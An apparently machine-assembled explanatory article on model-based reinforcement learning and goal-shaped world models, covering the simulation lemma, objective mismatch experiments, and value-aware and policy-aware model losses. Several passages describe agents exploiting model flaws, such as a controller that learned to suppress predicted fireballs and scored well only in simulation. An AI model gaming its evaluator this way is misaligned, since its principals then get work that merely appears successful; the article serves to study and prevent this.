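# Goal-shaped world models in model-based reinforcement learning

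## How an agent plans with a learned model, and what it means for the model to serve a goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize reward, a number its designers assign to outcomes. Model-based reinforcement learning adds a learned world model, which predicts what will follow from an action in a given situation. The agent can then try actions in the model before taking them in the world. Designers usually train the world model to predict as accurately as possible. They can also train it on a signal that depends on reward. The result is called a goal-shaped world model, and its predictions may be wrong wherever the errors don't reduce the agent's reward.

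### Reward, value and the Bellman update

In a simple example, a courier who delivers parcels on an electric bicycle chooses once an hour between two actions, delivering and recharging. The state is the situation at the start of the hour, which here is only whether the battery is charged or low. With a charged battery, an hour of delivering earns 10 euros, and the battery stays charged with probability 0.6 or becomes low with probability 0.4. With a low battery the bicycle is slow, so an hour of delivering earns 4 euros and leaves the battery low. An hour of recharging earns nothing and always ends with a charged battery. The euros are the rewards. The transitions are the probabilities of the next state, given the present state and the action.

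States, actions, transitions and rewards make up a Markov decision process, the setting for most of the field's theory. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, for example "deliver when charged, recharge when low". The return is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, ten euros earned an hour from now count as nine. Discounting also limits how far ahead an agent has to look. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) puts this horizon at roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps and proves a more exact version. By that version, everything after the courier's 46th hour adds less than one euro to the return.

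The value function gives, for each state, the return that a policy can expect from there on. Nobody has to add up endless futures to find it, because the value of a state equals the reward of the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads. As a rule of calculation this is the Bellman update:

V(s) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here a is the action that the policy picks in state s, R is the reward, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′, each weighted by its probability P. Suppose the courier delivers when charged and recharges when low, and both values start at zero. The first round of updates gives 10 for a charged battery and 0 for a low one. The second round gives 10 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0) = 15.4 for charged and 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for low. After many rounds the values settle at 73.5 and 66.2. The policy is a good one, because delivering on a low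 battery would be worth 4 + 0.9 × 66.2 = 63.6, less than the 66.2 from recharging.

### The model-based loop

That calculation used the true probabilities, which a learning agent does not have. A model-free agent does not estimate them, and instead learns values or a policy directly from the steps it has experienced. A model-based agent first learns a model of the transitions. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), a survey, describes the method as a loop. The agent acts in the environment and stores each step as a record of state, action, reward and next state. It then refits the model to the stored records, uses the model to improve its policy, and repeats the loop until its time runs out.

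Agents use the model in two main ways. Some simulate many sequences of actions in the model, take the first action of the best sequence, and plan again from the resulting state. Others train a policy on experience simulated by the model, so they do not need to search when choosing an action.

An agent can make mistakes inside a learned model without hurting anyone, so it needs less trial and error in the real environment. This matters more on a road or in a hospital than in a video game. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) add in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that a learned value function is specific to the policy that produced the data, whereas an agent can use a model of the environment to evaluate other policies too. An agent with an accurate model of the transitions can also plan for a new reward without gathering new experience, but a model shaped by one particular reward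 may lose this advantage.

### Maximum likelihood and the simulation lemma

Maximum-likelihood training is the usual way to fit the model. It picks the model that makes the recorded transitions as probable as possible. In a small world, this amounts to counting. If the courier's notebook shows 50 hours of delivering on a charged battery, and 30 of them ended with the battery still charged, the log-likelihood of the record is 30 ln p + 20 ln(1 − p), where p is the probability of staying charged. This is largest at p = 30/50 = 0.6. When there are too many states to count, a neural network replaces the table, and training raises the average log-probability that the network gives to each recorded next state. This objective does not include reward, so an error in predicting a step that greatly affects the total reward counts no more than an equally large error on a step that doesn't affect it.

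The standard defence of this indifference is the simulation lemma, which goes back to Kearns and Singh's 2002 paper. It compares one and the same policy in the real environment and in the model. Suppose the model's rewards are off by at most δ anywhere, and its next-state probabilities by at most ε, summing the absolute differences over all next states. In the form that Luo and colleagues give, the true value V and the value V̂ in the model then obey

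|V − V̂| ≤ δ / (1 − γ) + γ ε Rₘₐₓ / (2(1 − γ)²)

where Rₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward. In words, if the model is accurate enough everywhere, any policy earns in reality nearly what it earns in the model. The reasoning behind the second term is short. At each step the model puts at most a share ε/2 of the probability on the wrong next states, and landing in a wrong state can cost at most a whole future of rewards, which is Rₘₐₓ/(1 − γ). The error can recur at every step, and so the horizon 1/(1 − γ) comes in a second time. Luo and colleagues give this squared growth as the reason why some agents simulate fewer than ten steps at a stretch.

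Lobel and Parr (2024) explain in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that an agent that follows the best policy in its model does worse than the truly best policy by at most twice the value error. The error can count twice because the model can underrate the truly best policy and overrate the one the agent chooses.

Wei and colleagues name two weak points in this defence. One is limited capacity. In a large environment, the model may still have errors however much data it is trained on, because no setting of its parameters reproduces the world exactly. It then matters a great deal which errors remain, and maximum likelihood determines them without regard to reward. A network that has to predict camera images may use its capacity on a large, static background and fail to model the small moving object on which the task depends. Kearns and Singh did not address this case, since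 they assumed that the agent observes the state and did not consider state spaces too large for a table.

The other weak point is that a policy can leave the data. The lemma above needs a limit on the error in the worst state, which Luo and colleagues consider hard to achieve or even to assess. A later version, which both surveys give, replaces it with an average over the states and actions that the behaviour policy visited, the behaviour policy being the one that collected the data. Maximum-likelihood training does reduce that average. The price is an extra term. Write m for the average gap between true and modelled next-state probabilities on the data, and d for the largest gap, in any state, between the choices of the policy under evaluation and those of the behaviour policy. Both are Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.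 For the expected returns J in the environment and Ĵ in the model, Wei and colleagues give

|J − Ĵ| ≤ √2 γ Rₘₐₓ (√m + 2√d) / (1 − γ)²

A better model reduces m but not d. The agent can keep d small only by staying close to the behaviour policy, but the purpose of learning is usually to improve on that policy.

The courier example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the courier has always recharged a low battery, so the notebook has no record of delivering on one. The counting rule in Luo and colleagues' survey fills such a gap by treating all next states as equally likely, so the model predicts that a low battery will recover by itself half the time during deliveries. The model still matches every entry in the notebook. But a planner that knows the pay rates will now deliver on a low battery, because the predicted value is 69.7, against 68.6 for recharging. Starting from a charged battery,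 the new plan has a predicted value of 76.3, but on the real bicycle it is worth 53.0, against 73.5 for the old habit. Planning makes this kind of failure likely because a search for the best predicted outcome favours actions whose value the model overestimates. The second bound doesn't help, because the behaviour policy never delivered on a low battery and d is therefore infinite. An agent that kept collecting data would discover the mistake within hours, but one that had to learn from a fixed set of records would not.

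*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) traces the trust in model accuracy to system identification, the engineering practice of fitting a model of a machine and then designing its controller. That practice assumes practically unlimited data from the whole state space. A reinforcement-learning agent tries to learn from little data, and that data clusters along the paths toward its goal.

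The original bound is loose when the model's error is large. In the courier's case ε is 1, and the formula allows a value error of 450 euros, although no policy could earn more than 100. Lobel and Parr trace this to the usual proof, which adds newly misplaced probability at every step until the total exceeds 1. They instead track the probability on which the model and the world still agree, which is at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ after t steps, and get a bound of about 82 euros here. The plan's actual error, starting from a low battery, is about 30 euros. Their bound cannot be tightened, because they construct a pair of two-state environments whose values differ by exactly the amount it allows.

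*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that, if the analysis cannot be tightened further, any gain has to come from elsewhere, and it points to the model's training objective. Lambert and colleagues found evidence for this view in simulated control tasks, where a higher likelihood did not reliably bring a higher reward. They named this gap objective mismatch.

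### Three ways to depart from the truth

Some errors cost nothing at all. Jamieson, in *lecture 2b*, of a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning, states the simulation lemma as an equation instead of a bound:

Q^π − Q̂^π = γ (I − γP̂^π)⁻¹ (P − P̂) V^π

Q^π is the value of taking a given action first and following policy π afterwards, and Q̂^π is the same quantity in the model. P and P̂ are the tables of real and modelled transition probabilities, I is the identity matrix, and the inverse matrix adds up the effect of errors over all later steps. The errors P − P̂ matter only through their product with the value function V^π. If a model confuses two next states of equal value, that product is zero and the mistake doesn't affect the return.

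A model can differ from the real environment by leaving out details. The courier's model leaves out the colour of the parcels, which does no harm, and the weather, which might matter a good deal if a headwind drains the battery. Research on state abstraction studies ways to merge states while preserving what matters about the transitions, the policy or the values.

A model can also make false predictions that yield the right values. Suppose the battery gauge has a half-full reading, a half-full battery is worth 70.6, and the model predicts this reading after every hour of delivering on a charged battery. The real bicycle never shows this reading, but the true average over next states, 0.6 × 73.5 + 0.4 × 66.2, is also 70.6, so the Bellman update is correct and the courier plans exactly as before. A change in the pay rates or the policy could break this agreement. Value-equivalence methods,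 which look for models of this sort, are the most common answer to objective mismatch in Wei and colleagues' survey.

Finally, a model can be biased toward good or bad outcomes, which makes the values computed from it wrong. The courier's model was optimistic by accident, but designers also add bias deliberately. In R-MAX, an exploration algorithm that Luo and colleagues describe, the model predicts that any action the agent has seldom tried will earn the largest possible reward and leave the state unchanged. The planner therefore tries the action, and after enough tries the model uses the recorded averages instead. Agents that learn from a fixed set of records often use the opposite bias, with penalties that make a policy's unfamiliar territory look worse than the model predicts. Wei and colleagues also describe a model trained to give a sequence of events more probability the higher its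 return, together with weights that correct for this distortion when the agent computes a policy's expected return.

Engineers have practical reasons to accept each of these departures, and training a model for its usefulness can produce any of them. Such training may be an ordinary design choice that we can judge by the agent's reward alone, or it may make an agent harmful even when the agent acts sensibly given its beliefs. The courier who rides on with a low battery, expecting it to recover, has planned correctly given that belief. This matters more when an agent acts for someone else, its principal, and people judge it by intent alignment, meaning whether it is trying to do what the principal wants, given what it believes.

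## Cartpole and half-cheetah: accurate models that control badly

Lambert and colleagues tested the link between accuracy and reward on two standard simulated tasks. In cartpole, a cart moves along a rail to balance a pole hinged on top of it. In half-cheetah, a two-legged body earns reward for running forward. On either task, a model-based agent alternates between two problems. To train its model, it maximizes the likelihood of the recorded transitions:

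maximize over θ: Σᵢ log p(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ; θ)

To act, it looks for the actions that promise the most reward over the next h steps, using the same model to predict the states:

maximize over aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₕ: E[r(sₜ, aₜ) + … + r(sₜ₊ₕ, aₜ₊ₕ)]

The reward occurs only in the second formula.

### Likelihood against reward

The agents in these experiments used PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), a 2018 algorithm. Its model is a group of neural networks that each output a probability distribution over the next state. PETS plans by searching over action sequences, and for a few rounds it samples new sequences near the best ones. It plans 25 steps ahead in cartpole and 30 in half-cheetah.

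Lambert and colleagues gathered 1,000 cartpole models and 2,400 half-cheetah models from PETS runs. They measured the reward that a controller earned with each model, averaged over ten trials, and the likelihood that each model gave to three kinds of data. The expert data came from nearly perfect runs, which in cartpole meant a reward above 179 out of a possible 180. The on-policy data came from the end of a PETS run that had solved the task. The third dataset covered the whole space of states and actions, with an even grid of 16,807 points for cartpole and 200,000 random points for half-cheetah, which has too many dimensions for a grid. Lambert and colleagues report these correlations between likelihood and reward:

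| Data used to score the models | Cartpole | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| On-policy | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Whole state-action space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

Lambert and colleagues argue that the correlation would be perfect if the assumptions behind model-based reinforcement learning held in full. That is a strict standard, since a cartpole controller that already earns 180 cannot gain from a better model. Still, in the cartpole column, the models had learned from data that PETS collected on its way to the goal, and their accuracy across the whole grid was almost unrelated to how well they controlled the cart. The half-cheetah column is harder to interpret because the rewards on the expert plot fall into two clusters, which Lambert and colleagues connect to an unrecoverable failure in the early trials. The correlations also rose somewhat when they measured likelihood on unbroken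 stretches of a trajectory instead of on shuffled points.

They also trained 50 cartpole models of each type on the grid data. After every pass through the data, they measured the model's error on held-out data and the reward a controller earned with it. Networks that predicted a single next state and minimized squared error never reached full performance. With networks that predicted a distribution, the reward peaked and later fell, while the held-out error was still slowly improving after 500 passes. Choosing the model with the lowest held-out error would therefore have meant missing an earlier model that gave better control.

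Part of this result comes from the choice of held-out data. As the models trained on the grid, their error on the on-policy data began to rise before the reward fell, so it signaled the problem earlier than their error on the grid did. Lambert and colleagues find this encouraging because it suggests that designers could prevent the mismatch in simple tasks.

Models trained on on-policy data had the opposite weakness. Their error on the grid grew quickly, and control got worse the farther Lambert and colleagues moved the cart's target from the centre of the rail. The training data had clustered around the old target. A model can thus become specific to one goal through its data, even when its loss contains no reward.

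### A model tuned to fail

A weak correlation doesn't show whether a model with a high likelihood can be very bad for control, so Lambert and colleagues tried to make one. They took a network from the last trial of a cartpole run. The controller earned a reward of 176 with this network, and its log-likelihood on held-out on-policy data was 4.827. They then used a search algorithm to change only the network's last layer, which holds about 1% of its parameters.

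The algorithm, CMA-ES, tests random variations of the model and samples new ones around the best of them. It needs no gradients, so it can be used even though the reward of a whole trial is not a differentiable function of the model's parameters. The search favoured variations with which the controller earned less reward, and heavily penalised any that lowered the held-out likelihood. The final model had a slightly higher likelihood than the original, but with it the controller earned 98 over five trials, 44% less than with the original.

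Lambert and colleagues compared the actions planned with the two models along an expert trajectory and found a clear difference only at one peak, at step 25. That difference was enough to ruin control, even though the change to the model barely affected its average likelihood.

The test proves that such models exist, but it cannot show how often ordinary training produces them, because the search was designed to find a bad controller. Lambert and colleagues found some evidence on this among the ordinary half-cheetah models, where some pairs had similar likelihoods but extremely different rewards. They also examined these models' planned actions and found no clear reason for the difference.

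### Weighting the data by distance from the best path

If training spends effort on transitions that don't matter, an obvious repair is to make those transitions count for less. Lambert and colleagues multiplied the loss on each data point by a weight

ω = c · exp(−d*)

where d* is the distance from that point to the nearest of the 200 points on an expert trajectory, and c is a constant. Points on the expert trajectory get a weight of 1, and points at the edge of the grid get a weight of about 0. They tried the weighting on cartpole with training sets of 10 to 2,500 points, drawn from narrower or wider bands around the expert trajectory.

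The weighting improved control when the training set was small. With larger sets, the results varied more from run to run. The weighting probably helped because, when a network has few examples, fitting distant points makes it less accurate near the path, where the controller uses its predictions. A network with plenty of examples near the path has less to gain. In a separate cartpole test, Lambert and colleagues found that adding up to 20,000 random transitions to the training data slowed learning, which fits this explanation.

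The training data must also cover some of the area around the best path. PETS controlled worse when the training points lay too close to the expert trajectory. Its planner samples actions at random and so strays from that trajectory, and a model trained without such small deviations can't help the controller correct them.

The repair is circular because d* measures the distance to the solution that the agent is supposed to find. Lambert and colleagues call the method impractical when nobody knows the optimal trajectory in advance, and they suggest that an agent might estimate the trajectory and the weights together as it learns. They also considered weighting each transition by its own reward, which needs no expert, but they expected this to concentrate accuracy near the target and neglect the path to it. In the earlier courier example, a loss weighted by reward would ignore the hour of recharging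 because it earns nothing, although the good policy depends on it. Later losses weight errors by their effect on the value function, which includes such delayed benefits.

The evidence from 2020 covers only one algorithm and two simulated tasks, and the training-time, adversarial and weighting experiments used only cartpole. Wei and colleagues cite later work in which further gains in model accuracy improved performance less and less, but they also give an argument for ordinary training. In theory, learning from single transitions loses nothing that an optimal agent needs, provided the agent tracks its uncertainty about the model's parameters and accounts for it when planning. On this view, the mistake is planning with one best guess as if it were certain. They add that tracking the full uncertainty is generally intractable, so the argument gives designers little practical help.

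### Errors that compound and errors that a planner exploits

Compounding error is one of two other problems that people often describe as objective mismatch. An agent that simulates 25 steps feeds each predicted state back into the model as the start of the next step, so a small early error affects every later prediction. Wei and colleagues call compounding error one of the main manifestations of objective mismatch, because the model learns from single steps while the planner uses long sequences. But compounding error and objective mismatch can occur separately, and a designer can reduce compounding error without considering reward.

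In *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026) change only the network's loss and keep its architecture. Summing the likelihood along a whole recorded trajectory changes little if the model starts every step from the true recorded state. The sum is then just a collection of single-step losses, and the same parameters remain the best ones as long as the network's internal features stay fixed. So they also train the model on its own predictions, starting each step from the state it last predicted. They combine this with a score that penalizes large errors roughly in proportion to their size, whereas the usual Gaussian likelihood penalizes them by the square, so a few outliers can dominate training.

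Multi-step training with this score consistently beat single-step likelihood at long-range prediction on 18 dynamical systems and on data from an unstable real robot. None of these losses includes a reward, so they also improve accuracy about things that don't affect any decision.

The other problem is model exploitation, in which a planner steers toward the places where the model is too optimistic, as the courier's planner did with the low battery. A well-known case comes from *World Models* (2018), by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. They trained a controller to dodge monsters' fireballs in a Doom-based game, entirely inside a learned model of the game. The controller found a way of moving that made the model predict almost no fireballs, so it did very well in the simulated game and badly in the actual one. Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the model's predictions more random,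 so that the controller could not rely on the flaw.

In the adversarial cartpole test, a search changed the model but not the planning method, whereas in the fireball game, a search changed the controller but not the model. Planning or control can therefore exploit a model whatever its training objective, even if the loss includes reward.

In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure exploitation by what they call the exploitability gap, which is the return the model predicts for a policy optimized inside it minus the return that policy earns in reality. For the courier's plan to deliver on a low battery, the gap was 76.3 − 53.0 = 23.3 euros.

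Yu and colleagues surveyed about forty recent works that use world models to build, train or evaluate embodied agents, such as robots, that act through a body. They found essentially none that reported this gap. They counted from the metrics recorded for their own tables and did not audit every appendix, but the result suggests that most of these works would have missed the failure that Ha and Schmidhuber described.

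### Which errors cost success

Correlations across naturally trained models cannot separate how much error a model makes from where that error occurs. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, controlled both in a small world of 8 × 8 cells, where an agent must pick up a key, open a door in a wall and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve numbers describe each state. Six matter for the task: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six are distractors, including a colour that stays fixed through an episode, a bit that flips at every step, and an object that jumps at random.

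Wang and colleagues made most of their models by adding random noise to the states predicted by the environment's true rules, rather than by training. They combined eight noise levels for the six task-relevant numbers in the state with six levels for the distractors, which gave 48 models. The same planner used every model to simulate all 256 sequences of four actions, and scored the resulting states with the exact optimal value function. The study compared two measures of accuracy. Total error is the squared prediction error averaged over all twelve numbers and ten simulated steps, while decision-relevant error counts only the six relevant numbers.

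| Noise on relevant numbers (in cells) | Noise on distractors | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.152 | 0.23 | 37% |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.864 | 0 | 97% |

The second and third models differ by 1% in total error but by 60 percentage points in success rate. The fourth has twelve times the total error of the third, with no loss in success. Across the 48 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.32 for total error and −0.98 for decision-relevant error. When Wang and colleagues added seven trained networks, the correlations across all 55 models were −0.25 and −0.84, respectively.

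The relevant noise did no harm until it was large enough to move a predicted position into a neighbouring cell. Success stayed at 97% up to a noise level of 0.10 cells, then fell to 85% at 0.20 and 46% at 0.30. Longer simulation made the relevant noise more harmful. Errors on the distractors also grew with every simulated step but never hurt the agent's performance, so errors can compound without affecting control.

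Some of this follows from the design. The planner uses only the six relevant numbers, so errors in the distractors cannot affect its decisions, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions depend on decision-relevant information by definition. The experiment also shows how large the effect is, and that ranking models by total error can be almost the same as ranking them at random.

The seven trained networks are a harder test, and neither measure predicted success on them. Both had a correlation of +0.43 with success, meaning that higher error went with better planning. Wang and colleagues attribute this to differences in the amount of training data. A network trained on 20,000 transitions with equal weight on all twelve numbers succeeded 75% of the time. When they dropped the distractors from the training loss, the network had the lowest decision-relevant error of the seven but succeeded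 only 4% of the time, because its simulated states drifted away from anything in its training data. Putting extra weight on the relevant numbers lowered success to 35%. Putting extra weight on two rare events, picking up the key and opening the door, gave 79%, but the margin of error is too wide to call that an improvement.

Wang and colleagues trained an eighth network, a case study outside the group of seven, on 12,000 transitions from random behaviour, in which the agent seldom picks up the key. Its average error was small on every number it predicted, but at the moment of pickup it predicted 0.19 for "carrying the key", below the 0.5 threshold that opens the door. Every plan that led through the wall therefore looked hopeless, and the agent wandered on the near side and never succeeded. The model made the right plan look worse than it was, so the failure did not come from the planner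 exploiting an optimistic error. Because pickups were rare, the low average error hid the mistake.

A change of task can turn a harmless error into a serious one. In a second version of the world, the fixed colour determines which of two cells is the goal, and the other cell is a hazard with a reward of −1. Wang and colleagues compared a model with noise on the colour to one with equally strong noise on the flipping bit. In the original task, the agent succeeded 97% of the time with either model. In the new task, its success rate with the colour-noise model fell to 82%, and it entered the hazard in 35 of 240 episodes, even though that model had a slightly lower total error than the other. The planner looked only one step ahead, so compounding error was not the cause. Someone designing a model for the first task alone would have had no reason to make it predict the colour accurately.

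Decision-relevant error shares a weakness with the weighting in Lambert and colleagues' repair, because both require knowing in advance what matters. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate the relevance of each number from exploratory data and a learned value function. The estimate placed about 40% of the weight on distractors, and the resulting measure predicted success no better than total error. Leaving relevant numbers out of the measure did no harm among the 48 noise models, but including the fixed colour in the measure weakened the correlation from −0.98 to −0.45 in the original task. A measure based on the difference in value between the predicted and the true state did as well as decision-relevant error, but it required the exact optimal value function, which is rarely available outside small worlds like this one.

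### Judging a model by its declared use

If the same error is harmless in one task and costly in another, no single score can measure how faithful a model is. Yu and colleagues make this argument about recent world models, many of which generate video for training and testing robots. They propose that developers declare a "decision contract" for each model, naming the tasks, the kinds of policies, the available actions, the prediction horizon, and the model's intended use. Picture quality is a reasonable measure for a model that only has to generate plausible video. But if a model will help choose a robot's actions, its developers have to show that it predicts the results of those actions, including actions that are rare in the training data.

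The survey found that many works don't make this distinction. The most common evidence was how accurately a model reproduced recorded footage and how well a robot trained with it succeeded. Neither isolates the model's contribution, because the robot's success also depends on the reward model, the planner and the training data. Only about a dozen works checked whether the model ranked policies in the same order as reality. In the benchmark WorldArena, which combines sixteen measures of video quality with tests of practical use, the two kinds of measure ranked models differently.

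Yu and colleagues grant that picture quality can go along with usefulness in some settings, but they argue that it should not make up for a model's failure at its purpose. They therefore recommend reporting a separate score for each kind of evidence, from picture quality up to better decisions. For leaderboards that need a single number, they offer a rule that gives zero to any model that fails to predict the effects of actions, the outcomes or the ranking of policies, however good its video looks. They call the rule's numerical thresholds illustrative. The proposal is hard to follow on real robots, where each estimate of a policy's true return takes many trials, so they suggest a minimum evaluation there that includes running the plans the model rates highest and checking whether they succeed.

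## Value-aware losses: counting only the errors that change decisions

Value-aware losses train the model to reduce the difference in value between the predicted state and the true state. Wang and colleagues used this difference only to score finished models, and they computed it with the exact optimal value function. A learning agent doesn't have that function, and the methods differ mainly in what they use instead.

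### The worst case over value functions

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call it overkill to fit a full model of the transitions by log-likelihood, because the fit ignores the decision problem and the algorithm that will solve it. A planner that works by Bellman updates takes only one number from the model for each state and action, the expected value of the next state. Their method, value-aware model learning (VAML), trains the model to get that number right. If the value function V were known, the loss for one state and action would be

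| Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′) |²

and the full loss would be its average over the data.

Suppose the state also records whether the courier ended the hour north or south of a river. The pay is the same on both banks, so on either one a charged battery is worth 73.5 euros and a low one 66.2. After an hour of delivering on a charged battery, the true probability of ending up north is 0.9, and the true probability that the battery is still charged is 0.6. One model swaps the probabilities of the two banks but gets the battery right, while another gets the banks right but is slightly wrong about the battery.

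| Model's error | Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth | Error in expected value | Value-aware loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| North with probability 0.1 instead of 0.9 | 1.76 | 0 euros | 0 |
| Battery stays charged with probability 0.7 instead of 0.6 | 0.023 | 0.73 euros | 0.53 |

Likelihood training minimizes the divergence, so it treats the harmless error as nearly eighty times worse than the one that distorts the courier's values.

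The difficulty is that nobody knows V when the training starts, since the agent needs a model to compute it. Farahmand and colleagues therefore choose a class F of value functions, those that the planner is able to represent, and minimize the error for whichever member of F makes it largest:

minimize over P̂: (1/n) Σᵢ max over V in F of | V(s′ᵢ) − Σ P̂(s′ | sᵢ, aᵢ) V(s′) |²

Here s′ᵢ is the next state in the i-th record. A model with a low loss gives nearly correct Bellman updates for any value function in F that the planner reaches.

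*Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (Farahmand, 2018) compares this worst case with the likelihood objective. The worst-case error in expected value is at most the largest possible value times the square root of twice the divergence, so a good enough likelihood fit also gives good Bellman updates. The reverse does not hold. In the extreme case where F contains only constant functions, every model has a worst-case error of zero, however inaccurate it is.

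The choice of F determines how much the loss can ignore. If the courier's planner can represent only values that depend solely on the battery, reversing the banks still doesn't change the predicted value. If F contains every function with values between 0 and 100 euros, it includes one that makes the north worth 100 and the south worth 0. The error about the banks can then change the predicted value by up to 0.8 × 100 = 80 euros, compared with 10 euros for the error about the battery, so the loss again ranks errors by size. Farahmand cites a similar 2018 result by Kavosh Asadi and colleagues. When F contains all functions whose slope is at most 1, the worst-case error equals the Wasserstein distance, a general measure of how far apart two distributions lie that doesn't depend on reward. The maximum inside the loss is also hard to compute unless F has a simple structure, such as linear functions.

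### Fitting the model to the current value estimate

Iterative VAML (Farahmand, 2018) avoids the maximum by fitting the model to the planner's current value estimate. The planner starts with the immediate rewards as its first estimate and repeatedly applies the Bellman update, using the best action each time. In each round, it uses the model only to average the current estimate over next states, so the model only needs to get that average right. In the courier's first round, the best immediate rewards are 10 euros with a charged battery and 4 euros with a low one, and the correct average after an hour of delivering is 7.6. A model that predicted some other state worth 7.6 would work equally well in this round. It might fail in the next round, when the values have changed, so the agent fits a new model each time.

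Each round begins with new transitions from the real environment. The agent fits the model to all its records with the loss above, using the current estimate in place of the maximum over F, and then computes the next estimate with the new model. Farahmand proves that after K rounds the resulting policy falls short of the best one, on average, by at most

2γ / (1 − γ)² × [ C (ε + γe) + 2γᴷ Rₘₐₓ ]

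Here e is the largest error in the model's expected next values over all rounds, and ε is the largest error the agent makes when it fits a value function to the results of an update. The squared horizon from the simulation lemma remains, but the model's errors now count only through their effect on the values. C measures how far future policies can stray from the data. It becomes infinite if they can reach something the data never covers, as with the courier delivering on a low battery. Farahmand left experiments to future work.

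### VaGraM: weighting each error by the slope of the value function

When others tried iterative VAML with neural networks, it did worse than plain likelihood training. Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, investigated why on a small task, swinging a pendulum upright. They trained models against a sequence of value functions from a model-free learner, changing the value function every 1,000 training steps. With linear models, iterative VAML was stable and had the smallest error in expected value. With a neural network of 16 hidden neurons, it fitted the first value function but diverged as soon as the value function changed.

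The network had learned to predict states that the pendulum cannot reach. A value function learned from data gives arbitrary values where there is no data, and some of them happen to equal the value of the true next state. A model that predicts such a state has almost no loss until the next update of the value function, when the two values stop matching. By then the prediction is often too far from the recorded state for gradient descent to bring it back.

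Voelcker and colleagues' remedy, the value-gradient weighted model loss (VaGraM), never evaluates the value function at a predicted state. It uses the slope of the value function at the recorded next state s′ to estimate how much a prediction ŝ′ gets the value wrong:

V(ŝ′) − V(s′) ≈ ∇V(s′) · (ŝ′ − s′)

Squaring this expression would leave a gap, because errors in different dimensions can cancel. If the slopes in two dimensions are 3 and 1, the errors 1 and −3 give 3 × 1 + 1 × (−3) = 0, and so do the errors 100 and −300, which are far too large for the estimate to be valid. VaGraM therefore squares each dimension separately and adds the results:

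loss = Σᵢ Σⱼ (∂V/∂sⱼ)² (ŝ′ᵢⱼ − s′ᵢⱼ)²

The errors 1 and −3 now give a loss of 9 + 9 = 18. Multiplied by the number of dimensions, this sum is an upper bound on the squared estimate. If no slope is zero, the sum has a single minimum, at the recorded next state. VaGraM thus gives up most of VAML's freedom, since it no longer accepts a different state merely because the value is equal. The value function only sets how heavily to weight the error in each dimension of each prediction.

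In theory, this should help when the model is too small for its environment or has irrelevant things to predict. Voelcker and colleagues tested both cases on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used an existing algorithm that trains its policy on simulated experience and changed only the model's loss. With the algorithm's usual networks, four hidden layers of 200 neurons, VaGraM and likelihood training did equally well. With 64 neurons per layer and only two or three layers, the likelihood-trained agent quickly lost performance, and with the smallest networks it could not keep the robot upright even briefly. VaGraM kept almost all of its original return.

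In the other test, Voelcker and colleagues added distractors to the robot's observations, which were irregularly changing numbers unrelated to the task. Both methods reached a return of about 3,200 without distractors and stayed close to that with five. With 15, VaGraM did significantly better over 16 runs, and with 20, neither method could consistently keep the robot stable. The value function's slopes for the distractors shrink only as it learns that they don't matter, and Voelcker and colleagues attribute the failure at 20 to too little data for learning this. Wang and colleagues had the same trouble when they estimated relevance from data. These results come from a single task, Hopper. VaGraM's advantage appears when the model cannot fit everything, and on a wider set of simulated robots with large networks it only matched likelihood training.

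### Transition Occupancy Matching

Ma, Sivakumar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Policy-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Transition Occupancy Matching* that value-aware losses often need a reward that guides the agent closely from the start, since otherwise the early value functions are useless as a training signal. Their method, TOM, leaves values out of the model's loss and instead trains the model so that the current policy produces the same transitions, in the same proportions, as in the real environment. They justify this by showing that, up to a constant, the logarithm of the policy's return is at least its average log reward in the model minus the mismatch between the two sets of transitions.

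In practice, TOM is likelihood training with a weight on each record. A classifier learns to tell the current policy's transitions from the rest of the stored data. From the classifier's output, TOM computes a score for each state and action as it would a value function, but with relevance to the policy in place of reward. It then derives the weights from these scores. Lambert and colleagues tried a similar repair on cartpole, giving more weight to records near an expert's path. TOM uses the agent's current policy instead, so it doesn't require a solution in advance.

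Ma and colleagues first tested TOM on a toy car that can drive on a road, where steering works the same everywhere, or over rocks, where it works differently at every spot. They used a linear model, which can describe the road but not the rocks, and trained it on a fixed dataset of mostly random driving. TOM gave the road data more weight and earned much more reward than the same kind of agent with ordinary likelihood training. However, this test relied on already having a good solution, because one expert trajectory stood in for the current policy.

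Wei and colleagues report that TOM also did significantly better than VaGraM on simulated robots in all but one environment. This fits the objection to early value estimates, but it does not show which method handles irrelevant detail better. TOM weights each transition as a whole, so a model trained with it still uses capacity on every distractor the policy encounters. VaGraM can give a distractor less weight separately, which is how it handled 15 of them on Hopper.

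### How an early mistake can confirm itself

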